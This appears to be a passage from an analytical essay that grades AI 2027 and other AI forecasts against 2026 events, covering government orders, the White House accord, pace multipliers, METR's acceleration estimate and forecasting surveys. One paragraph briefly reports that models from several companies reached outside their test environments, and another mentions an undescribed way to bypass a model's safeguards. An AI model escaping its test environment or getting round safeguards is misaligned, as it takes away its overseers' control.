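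The government did not publish the order, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon researchers had discovered the method, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Four days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted customers. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

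On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", so the accord does not imply that anyone has built superintelligence as defined here. Each company promised to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It did not specify a testing method or establish a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

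The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

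State governments have gone further than the accord by passing laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

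### What the scenarios foresaw

*AI 2027* predicted events similar to some of these. In the scenario, officials see a powerful model before the public does, as the June executive order encourages. In May 2027, the scenario's government requires security clearances for people working on OpenBrain's models, and some foreign employees lose their roles. The real order to Anthropic also shut out foreign staff. The officials in the scenario are trying to stop spies, whereas Anthropic thought the real order was about a flaw in the model's safeguards.

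The scenario did not predict that the government would force a company to withdraw a model it was already selling. It predicted nearly the opposite relationship, with the President protecting OpenBrain in July 2027 from rivals who want regulation to slow it down. State legislatures play no part in the story up to September 2027.

The accord resembles the *AI 2027* scenario mostly in that officials in both worry about what AI might do and want more oversight. But the scenario's oversight committee includes government representatives and can decide whether the company keeps using its best AI, whereas the accord relies on each company's own directors and an auditor the company hires.

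Much of this difference may come from the scenario's assumption that one company leads. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the leading American company was at most two months ahead, not the three to nine months in the scenario. A government can make a single clear leader its partner, but when several companies are nearly level, it has good reason to buy from eight of them and negotiate with six. The same grading found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace, but hardly any of those were political.

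Aschenbrenner did better at predicting what would make officials pay attention. In *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, he expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking into critical systems. The accord includes a promise to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways, and it followed reports from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments. This gives some support to the link between alarming incidents and government attention, but the link from attention to a government project remains untested.

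### Other reasons for governments to act

Close observers of the June order disagree about its cause. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military use, and the commentator saw the order as another attempt to hurt the company. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues more broadly that the earlier executive order is typical of an administration that prefers wide discretion to ordinary rules.

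That explanation has had a modest forecasting success. When Trump signed the executive order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the supposedly voluntary system would work as compulsory licensing. By late June the government had blocked Anthropic's models and OpenAI had restricted its own, and the writer recorded the result in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Someone who knew how the administration governs could have made this prediction without any opinion on when superintelligence will arrive.

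A political event is weaker evidence of coming superintelligence when officials may have had a second motive, even if the first is real. Suppose alarm about AI had a 10% chance of producing an order like the one in June if superintelligence is coming by 2030, and a 4% chance if it isn't. The order would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If a feud had an independent 10% chance of producing the same order in either case, the total chance of an order would be 19% if superintelligence is coming and 13.6% if it isn't, so the ratio would fall to 1.4. A forecaster who starts at 30% should then move to about 37%, instead of the 52% that alarm alone would justify. Finding out why officials acted could improve the forecast more than finding another sign.

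Elections and rivalry can also lead governments to act on AI, whether or not superintelligence is near. The September accord came five weeks before congressional elections, in a year when opinion of AI was worsening, so politicians had a reason to look responsible. The United States also tightened its controls on chip exports to China in 2022, 2023 and 2024. If it tightens them again in August 2027, *AI 2027* will have made a correct prediction, but this will be only weak evidence for the scenario because further tightening was already likely.

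### Turning a vague prediction into a question

Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He described, among other things, a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location and Congress spending trillions. But he wrote that the project need not involve nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. A generous reader could count the military agreements of May 2026 as such a project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* even described Stargate, a private programme to build data centres, as a step towards it.

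*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a much more specific arrangement, in which the government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The paper suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the President compel companies to accept defence contracts, might make this possible, and that the project could leave no room for large training runs elsewhere. Its description helps to turn Aschenbrenner's prediction into a question that people can settle: will the US government control a centralised project to build frontier AI by 31 December 2028? The answer is yes if all of these conditions hold on any one day before the deadline:

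1. At least two of the five American companies with the most computing power for training AI have moved their most advanced work into one project.
2. A federal official has the authority to start or stop the project's training runs.
3. The project controls more than half of the five companies' combined computing power for training.
4. Public documents or sworn testimony confirm the first two conditions, and a research group named in advance estimates the third.

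Purchases of AI services, pre-release testing, export controls and voluntary promises don't count. Three judges chosen in advance settle disputes by majority vote, and they can correct the answer until the end of 2030 if evidence of a secret project emerges. These rules are fair to Aschenbrenner, because a joint venture run through defence contracts would qualify if officials controlled the training. None of the government's actions in 2026 would qualify.

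To estimate the likelihood ratio, a forecaster might put the chance of a yes at 15% if superintelligence is coming by 2030. The figure is low because the government could act too slowly or decide that private companies were doing well enough. If superintelligence is not coming by 2030, 3% seems reasonable, because fear of China or exaggerated company claims could still lead to a project. The table compares this question with the looser claim that "the government gets involved".

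| | The government gets involved | The government controls a centralised project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if superintelligence is coming by 2030 | 98% | 15% |
| Chance if it is not | 90% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 1.1 | 5 |
| New probability, starting from 30% | 32% | 68% |

These probabilities are guesses, and another forecaster could easily halve or double the 3%. At 6%, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and the new probability to 52%. The precise question is still much more informative if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, a 30% forecast falls only to 27%, so a no would be weak evidence about superintelligence, though strong evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim that a project was inevitable.

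One reply to him, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, argues that for such a project the US government would need to find a difficult step that it could stop China from copying. The writer doubts that the software built around a model is a good candidate, because a few engineers at the writer's own start-up made an effective version in a few months. Without such a step to protect, the comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker, and so is the case for expecting a project even if superintelligence is close.

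### Forecasts that change what they predict

Aschenbrenner predicted a government project, but he also argued that it was the only sensible choice, so his essay might make the project more likely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, and that it reached the mainstream when he published the essay in June 2024. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The essay may not have caused the recommendation, but forecasters can't treat the two as independent signs that a government project is coming.

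Such influence also makes the outcome less informative. If campaigning for a project raises its chance by five percentage points whether or not superintelligence is coming, the two probabilities in the last example rise from 15% and 3% to 20% and 8%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.5.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If companies read about the Chinese theft in *AI 2027* and improve their security, the theft may never happen, and the scenario will look wrong partly because companies acted on it.

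In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that people's reactions don't always make accurate public forecasts impossible. Let f(p) be the chance of an event after someone publishes a forecast of p. The forecast remains accurate if:

p = f(p)

Suppose a theft has a 60% chance of happening if nobody warns about it, and each ten points in the published forecast lead to enough extra security to lower that chance by five points. After a forecast of p, the true chance is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Publishing 60% would reduce the true chance to 30%, but publishing 40% would reduce it to 40%, matching the forecast. A matching forecast always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the true chance.

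The result helps only a forecaster who knows how officials and companies will react, and nobody knows this well for AI. Scenario authors could instead name a possible response to their warning in advance, such as a particular security standard, and publish one probability with it and one without, as with the slowdowns discussed earlier.

### The record of long-range political forecasts

Experts have a poor record on political events even when their forecasts don't influence anyone. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many forecasts were about whether some quantity would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did only slightly better than chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. About 15% of the events they considered impossible happened,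 and about a quarter of those they considered certain didn't. Tetlock later wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy declined the further ahead they forecast, nearing chance at about five years.

Some political questions remain predictable for longer, as the 25-year forecasts mentioned earlier showed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored those forecasts, which date from 1988 and 1997, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders, even over short periods. Accuracy also declined faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

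Nuclear weapons programmes take years and need particular materials, so specialists can study who has started one. There is no comparable record of how governments respond to superintelligence. *AI 2027* makes political predictions less than three years ahead, which is an advantage. However, most of its political predictions for 2027 depend on AI abilities that it also had to predict. An official's decision in a single crisis, like a border change, is also harder to predict than a slow weapons programme.

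President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons is a well-known failed forecast. In March 1963, when four countries had them, he said that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six or seven by 1975, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and still only nine in 2026.

But Kennedy had made his forecast conditional, saying this might happen "unless we are successful" in controlling the weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. American pressure later helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. It is hard to tell how many of the predicted nuclear powers these efforts prevented, and how many would never have built a bomb anyway. Kennedy gave no figure for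 how many there would be if the efforts succeeded, so his forecast can't be scored against what happened.

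## Scenarios graded against events

*AI 2027* is much easier to score than Kennedy's warning because it gives dated figures for test results, revenue, computing power and other quantities. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, have compared these figures with events several times. They summarize the results with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the predicted speed. A multiplier of 50% means that progress is half as fast as predicted.

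### How the pace multiplier works

If a quantity has reached a predicted value, we can measure its pace relative to the scenario by dividing the time the scenario allowed by the time it took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company was worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its pace was 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's.

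If a quantity is still short of the prediction, we can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software faults, the best score was 72% at the start. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The actual gain was 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13.

Revenue tends to grow by a constant factor, so its pace is better measured with logarithms. The scenario predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. If revenue started at $6 billion, it grew at log(20/6) / log(18/6), or 110%, of the predicted pace.

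The table combines these rough calculations with the AI Futures Project's calculation for time horizon and its estimate for coding uplift, which Second Thoughts reported.

| Measure | Pace |
|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | 110% |
| Time horizon | 104% |
| Company valuation | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19% |
| Coding uplift | 17% |

The mean of these five is 57%, and the median is 33%. The group's own grade also included other measures, such as computing power, which was mostly on pace.

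To turn a grade into a forecast, we stretch the scenario's timeline:

real date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the scenario) / pace

The next table applies this to three dates in the story.

| Date in the scenario | Months after April 2025 | At 60% | At 65% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 20 | January 2028 | November 2027 | July 2027 | February 2027 |
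| March 2027 (superhuman coder) | 23 | June 2028 | March 2028 | November 2027 | June 2027 |
| December 2027 (superintelligence) | 32 | September 2029 | May 2029 | November 2028 | April 2028 |

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the progress from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The date for superintelligence matches the table, but the dates for automated coding are several months earlier than those in the superhuman coder's row. They fit the first row much better, probably because an Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder and would arrive earlier in the scenario, around the end of 2026.

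This arithmetic assumes that the pace stays the same. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and when it adjusted for this in its model, the climb moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The pace could also increase. Most of the graded measures come from a period when AI contributed little to its own development, but the scenario's events in 2027 depend on AI doing most of the research, so the pace measured so far may be a poor guide to that stage.

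### The first grades

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside assessment, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. It described progress as about one month behind. Five months of predicted progress had taken six months, which is 83% of the predicted pace. If the delay kept growing in proportion, the superhuman coder would arrive in the summer of 2027 instead of March. The post noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

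In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its first grading of its own predictions, covering those for 2025. It found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. SWE-bench scores were the main surprise, but other forecasters had also overestimated them. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model got 81%. The leading companies' combined revenue was about twice what the same respondents had predicted.

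The descriptive predictions did better. In the scenario, companies would advertise agents as personal assistants for jobs like ordering food, but few people would use them. OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025, with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. Coding agents would also start to change programming. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, and usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The group counted the prediction about coding agents as right in spirit, although it doubted that many people were giving agents instructions through office chat programs, as they do in the scenario.

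The February grade of 65% was close to the pace the authors had expected, because the scenario was faster than their median forecasts. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median for the climb to superintelligence was 2028. If the delay were spread evenly, a climb in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027 would mean a pace of about 70%, close to the February grade. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, which would mean a pace of less than 40%, so the graded pace was faster than his forecast.

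### How the choice of method affects the grade

The 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category, then averaging across categories. Variants of this method gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred averaging by category, which prevents a large set of similar predictions from dominating the result. For example, if ten benchmark predictions are at 90% and one uplift prediction is at 20%, the average by item is 84% and the average by category is 55%. But there is no obviously correct way to define the categories. With 20 months of scenario time to the Automated Coder, it would arrive in early 2028 at 58% and in April 2027 at 84%.

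The grade for time horizon depends heavily on which prediction is used for comparison. Progress was 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the central path from the model the authors used in April 2025. It was only 66% when measured against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error and showed faster growth. A strict grader should probably use the published graph, because it is the prediction readers saw at the time. The 104% figure is more useful for judging whether the reasoning behind the model was sound.

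In July 2026 the group added a note to its February post, raising the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025. In the five-measure example, leaving out SWE-bench raises the mean from 57% to 66% with no change in actual progress.

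Dropping an old prediction is reasonable if a newer one covers the same ability. A recent measurement already includes any earlier delay, so keeping the old prediction counts that delay twice. If no later figure replaces a missed benchmark score, however, dropping the prediction leaves the miss out of the grade. The group could show the grade with and without the old predictions.

Coding uplift causes a different problem because, by February, the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the scenario began. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. Uplift was therefore far behind schedule even if it had grown as fast as predicted.

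Stretching the timeline makes little sense for such a measure. Suppose a quantity starts eight months behind and then grows exactly as predicted. After nine months it has reached the value predicted for the first month, so its pace is 1/9, or 11%. After 16 months its pace is 8/16, or 50%, although it is still eight months behind. This effect could explain some of the improvement in the overall grade during 2026.

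The stretched dates for uplift are also implausible. At 17% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in about 2035. But Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. This date is also uncertain because nobody knows the present uplift. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With Kokotajlo's other figures, a present uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027.

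Lifland and colleagues also graded their own work. To their credit, they published a spreadsheet of all the measurable predictions and reported bad results, including their largest error, which was on public attention to AI. A bigger problem is that they estimated both the prediction and the outcome for uplift. They also had to interpret conflicting evidence on other predictions. For example, the scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026. An index of test results suggested four months, but they doubted it because a four-month gap would mean China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which seemed false.

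An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027* and counts 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. This share can't be compared directly with the pace of 70% to 90%, which measures how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. If everything happened at 75% of the predicted speed, every prediction would come true late, and a strict count of on-time predictions would be zero. A count also gives a predicted protest the same weight as a predicted superhuman coder. The pace multiplier covers only predictions with numbers, so it leaves out events that either happen or don't.

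### Revenue

Of the scenario's economic predictions, revenue has held up best. The scenario's leading company takes in $45 billion during 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion by the middle of 2026 and about $67 billion in the third quarter. For a company growing steadily, the mid-year rate is a rough guide to the whole year's revenue, so the prediction was close and probably slightly low. However, the scenario kept the same company in the lead throughout, while the actual lead had passed from OpenAI to Anthropic since 2025.

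Second Thoughts objected that the 65% grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure how useful AI is. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue at the leading companies had since risen above the prediction. This is a fair answer about usefulness to customers, but it doesn't address the low figure for uplift, which is closer to the mechanism that produces superintelligence in the story.

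### METR's estimate of acceleration

Better evidence about that mechanism arrived on 5 November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main conclusions:

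- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.
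- AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.
- METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

The estimate was higher than earlier ones partly because METR could include unreleased Anthropic models. An earlier estimate, in a document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

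METR thought that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used this figure in their response on 10 November. They judged that it was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which doesn't have AI speeding up progress this much until about spring 2027. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range, so the five-month lead is also very uncertain.

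This doesn't contradict the August grade, which averaged many quantities. A company's AI can be less capable than the scenario predicted for that date and still be improving faster than predicted. However, the authors' view of how much AI helps with research changed sharply. Uplift was one of their worst predictions in August, but by November a closely related measure was well ahead of the scenario. The November measure is also more demanding. Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less than 1.7 times, because progress also depends on computing power.

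The result surprised the forecasters, because in August even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves little weight, because it relies on a few unusual runs of a model that had just failed. The team looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that their quickly written post might contain errors.

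Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that material. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

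The acceleration might also be smaller than it looks, or have other causes. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

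### How far the authors' forecasts moved

The grades rose slowly during 2026, while the authors' forecasts changed a great deal. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's new model predicted superintelligence in 2034. The table tracks Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, with April's figure from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and August's from the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues.

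| Date of forecast | Latest grade of *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | None | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | 65% | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo brought his median forward by about two years in eight months. Raising the pace from 65% to 75% moves the stretched date by only four months, so the grades can't explain most of the change. He said in August that he had moved his forecast only one month earlier to account for the 75% pace. The other authors still had later medians, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

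In November, the authors moved the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Zvi agreed that forecasts should move in this direction, but he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. The authors seemed to be abandoning the scenario's dates in January but had nearly returned to them by November, which suggests giving any single update limited weight.

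### Time horizons and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the usual measures greatly overstate what AI can do. METR's time horizons come from tasks that a computer can grade. Work inside a company is messier, with unclear goals and unreliable tools. OpenAI and Google had recently published data on how often their AI succeeded at tasks of different lengths in their own research.

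AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam compared these with horizons estimated from scores on the capabilities index, which were roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). By the same standard, the original forecast in *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too long.

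Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. The scenario had also said that real work could be much harder than the tests. But a factor of ten would not explain the whole gap, and Naam found that the gap was growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

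Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave an earlier, much less pessimistic estimate. It put the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a factor of two or three, with no sign of rapid growth. It also found that time horizons on especially easy-to-check software tasks were about 20 times longer than METR's. A single time horizon therefore doesn't show the very large differences between kinds of work.

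Naam and Redwood may disagree partly because of the success rate. Naam used 80%, and the horizons that Redwood discusses are mostly for 50%. Suppose an AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/8)^0.6)

A model succeeds half the time on tasks of eight hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes. Suppose that 15% of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a confusing request. Multiplying its success rate by 0.85 lowers the 50% horizon from eight hours to 4.4, and the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about five. These failures could therefore produce a gap of less than a factor of two at the 50% success rate and almost a factor of ten at 80%. Naam tried to correct for some of them, so they can't be the whole explanation unless his correction was too small.

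A constant gap between test and real horizons, even a large one, would delay the scenario by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Redwood's factor of two or three would mean a delay of only four to six months. If real horizons are also growing more slowly, as the OpenAI data suggest, the delay keeps getting longer. Five months of data from one company can't settle this, but they are a serious challenge to the 104% that *AI 2027* scored on time horizon. That score measures success on METR's tests, while the scenario needs AI that can replace programmers in a real company.

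Naam's data are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and seldom completes research on its own. A researcher can split a project into short tasks, give each one to an AI, and throw away the failures. This could speed up research a lot even if the AI usually fails at a full day's work. The link tested so far is therefore between AI assistance and faster research, whereas superintelligence in *AI 2027* depends on AI that carries out the research itself.

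### The two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, so it has a longer record. One evaluation gave its predictions a mean correctness of 1.43 out of 2. That is a good result for a detailed story written before ChatGPT, but the average doesn't show how many predictions failed. If each prediction was scored 0, 1 or 2, a mean of 1.43 could come from 43% fully right and 57% partly right, or from about 71% fully right and 29% completely wrong.

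Second Thoughts quoted an author's admission that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared, and a reply pointed out that this prediction came from the 2021 story, not *AI 2027*. The 2021 story mostly extended existing trends and described their effects on society. *AI 2027* does the same for its first two years, then predicts an unprecedented acceleration. Kokotajlo's record on trends is a reason to take his next trend forecast seriously, but it provides almost no evidence about how well he predicts such an acceleration, because the 2021 story ended before one.

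The non-political parts of "Situational Awareness" are harder to summarise in one score, because Aschenbrenner mostly gave rough orders of magnitude. He expected annual investment in AI to reach about $500 billion around 2026. In 2026, the five technology companies were investing roughly $700 billion a year, or 2.3% of American GDP, though not all of it was for AI. He also expected models to outperform many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, which looks right for written and mathematical work. His central claim, that AI might do an AI researcher's job by 2027, is still open.

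### What a good grade supports

Most of the graded predictions are about signs, like revenue growth, that would appear on both faster and slower paths to superintelligence. Correct predictions of this kind are evidence against a stall in AI progress, but only very weak evidence for *AI 2027* over a forecast of superintelligence in 2040.

Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 gave a 50% chance that the trends in the scenario would continue through 2026, and a 20% chance that superintelligence would follow by 2030 if they did. The probability of both happening was 10%. Once the trends have continued through 2026, it doubles to 20%, but the forecaster's estimate of the chance of superintelligence given those trends hasn't changed.

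METR's estimate is more relevant to the second number, because it concerns AI speeding up its own development. Suppose AI would cause a doubling like this in 40% of the futures where superintelligence arrives by 2030, and in 10% of the others. If nothing else could produce the finding, it would raise a 30% forecast of superintelligence by 2030 to 63%. But if there is also a separate 30% chance that faster spending, an unusually slow baseline or an error would produce the same finding, the forecast rises only to 40%. Releasing the redacted evidence could therefore improve the forecast more than another year of benchmark scores would.

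## How recent forecasts of AI progress have scored

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded a story they had written themselves, and they had to decide what many of its predictions meant. Forecasting surveys require less interpretation because the organisers write resolution criteria beforehand and anyone can compare the answers with the results. Enough questions from surveys since 2022 have now resolved to test an important link in scenario forecasts, from AI capability to economic change.

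### From 2022 to 2025

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities they put on what AI went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

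| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Good forecasters sometimes give a 10% chance to something that happens. Four such results in a row would be very bad luck if they were independent, but they probably have a common cause, since general improvements in language models raise scores on all four.

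Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more bullish than most experts.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
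|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
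| Americans who call computers or technology the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good apart from Cybench. Part of the large revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling from that figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

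On average, 77% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, so respondents were not badly overconfident overall. The share was 58% for revenue, but those forecasts were not independent tests of calibration, because the same surprising result affected all of them.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The three medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped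 the category.

### Forecasts for 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until after 2029.

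Todd blamed part of his error on thinking in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, are a better measure for scores that approach 100%. FrontierMath began at 2% in late 2024, or odds of 0.02. By the end of 2025 the odds were 0.69, about 34 times higher. If they had kept growing at that rate, the score in September 2026 would have been about 91%.

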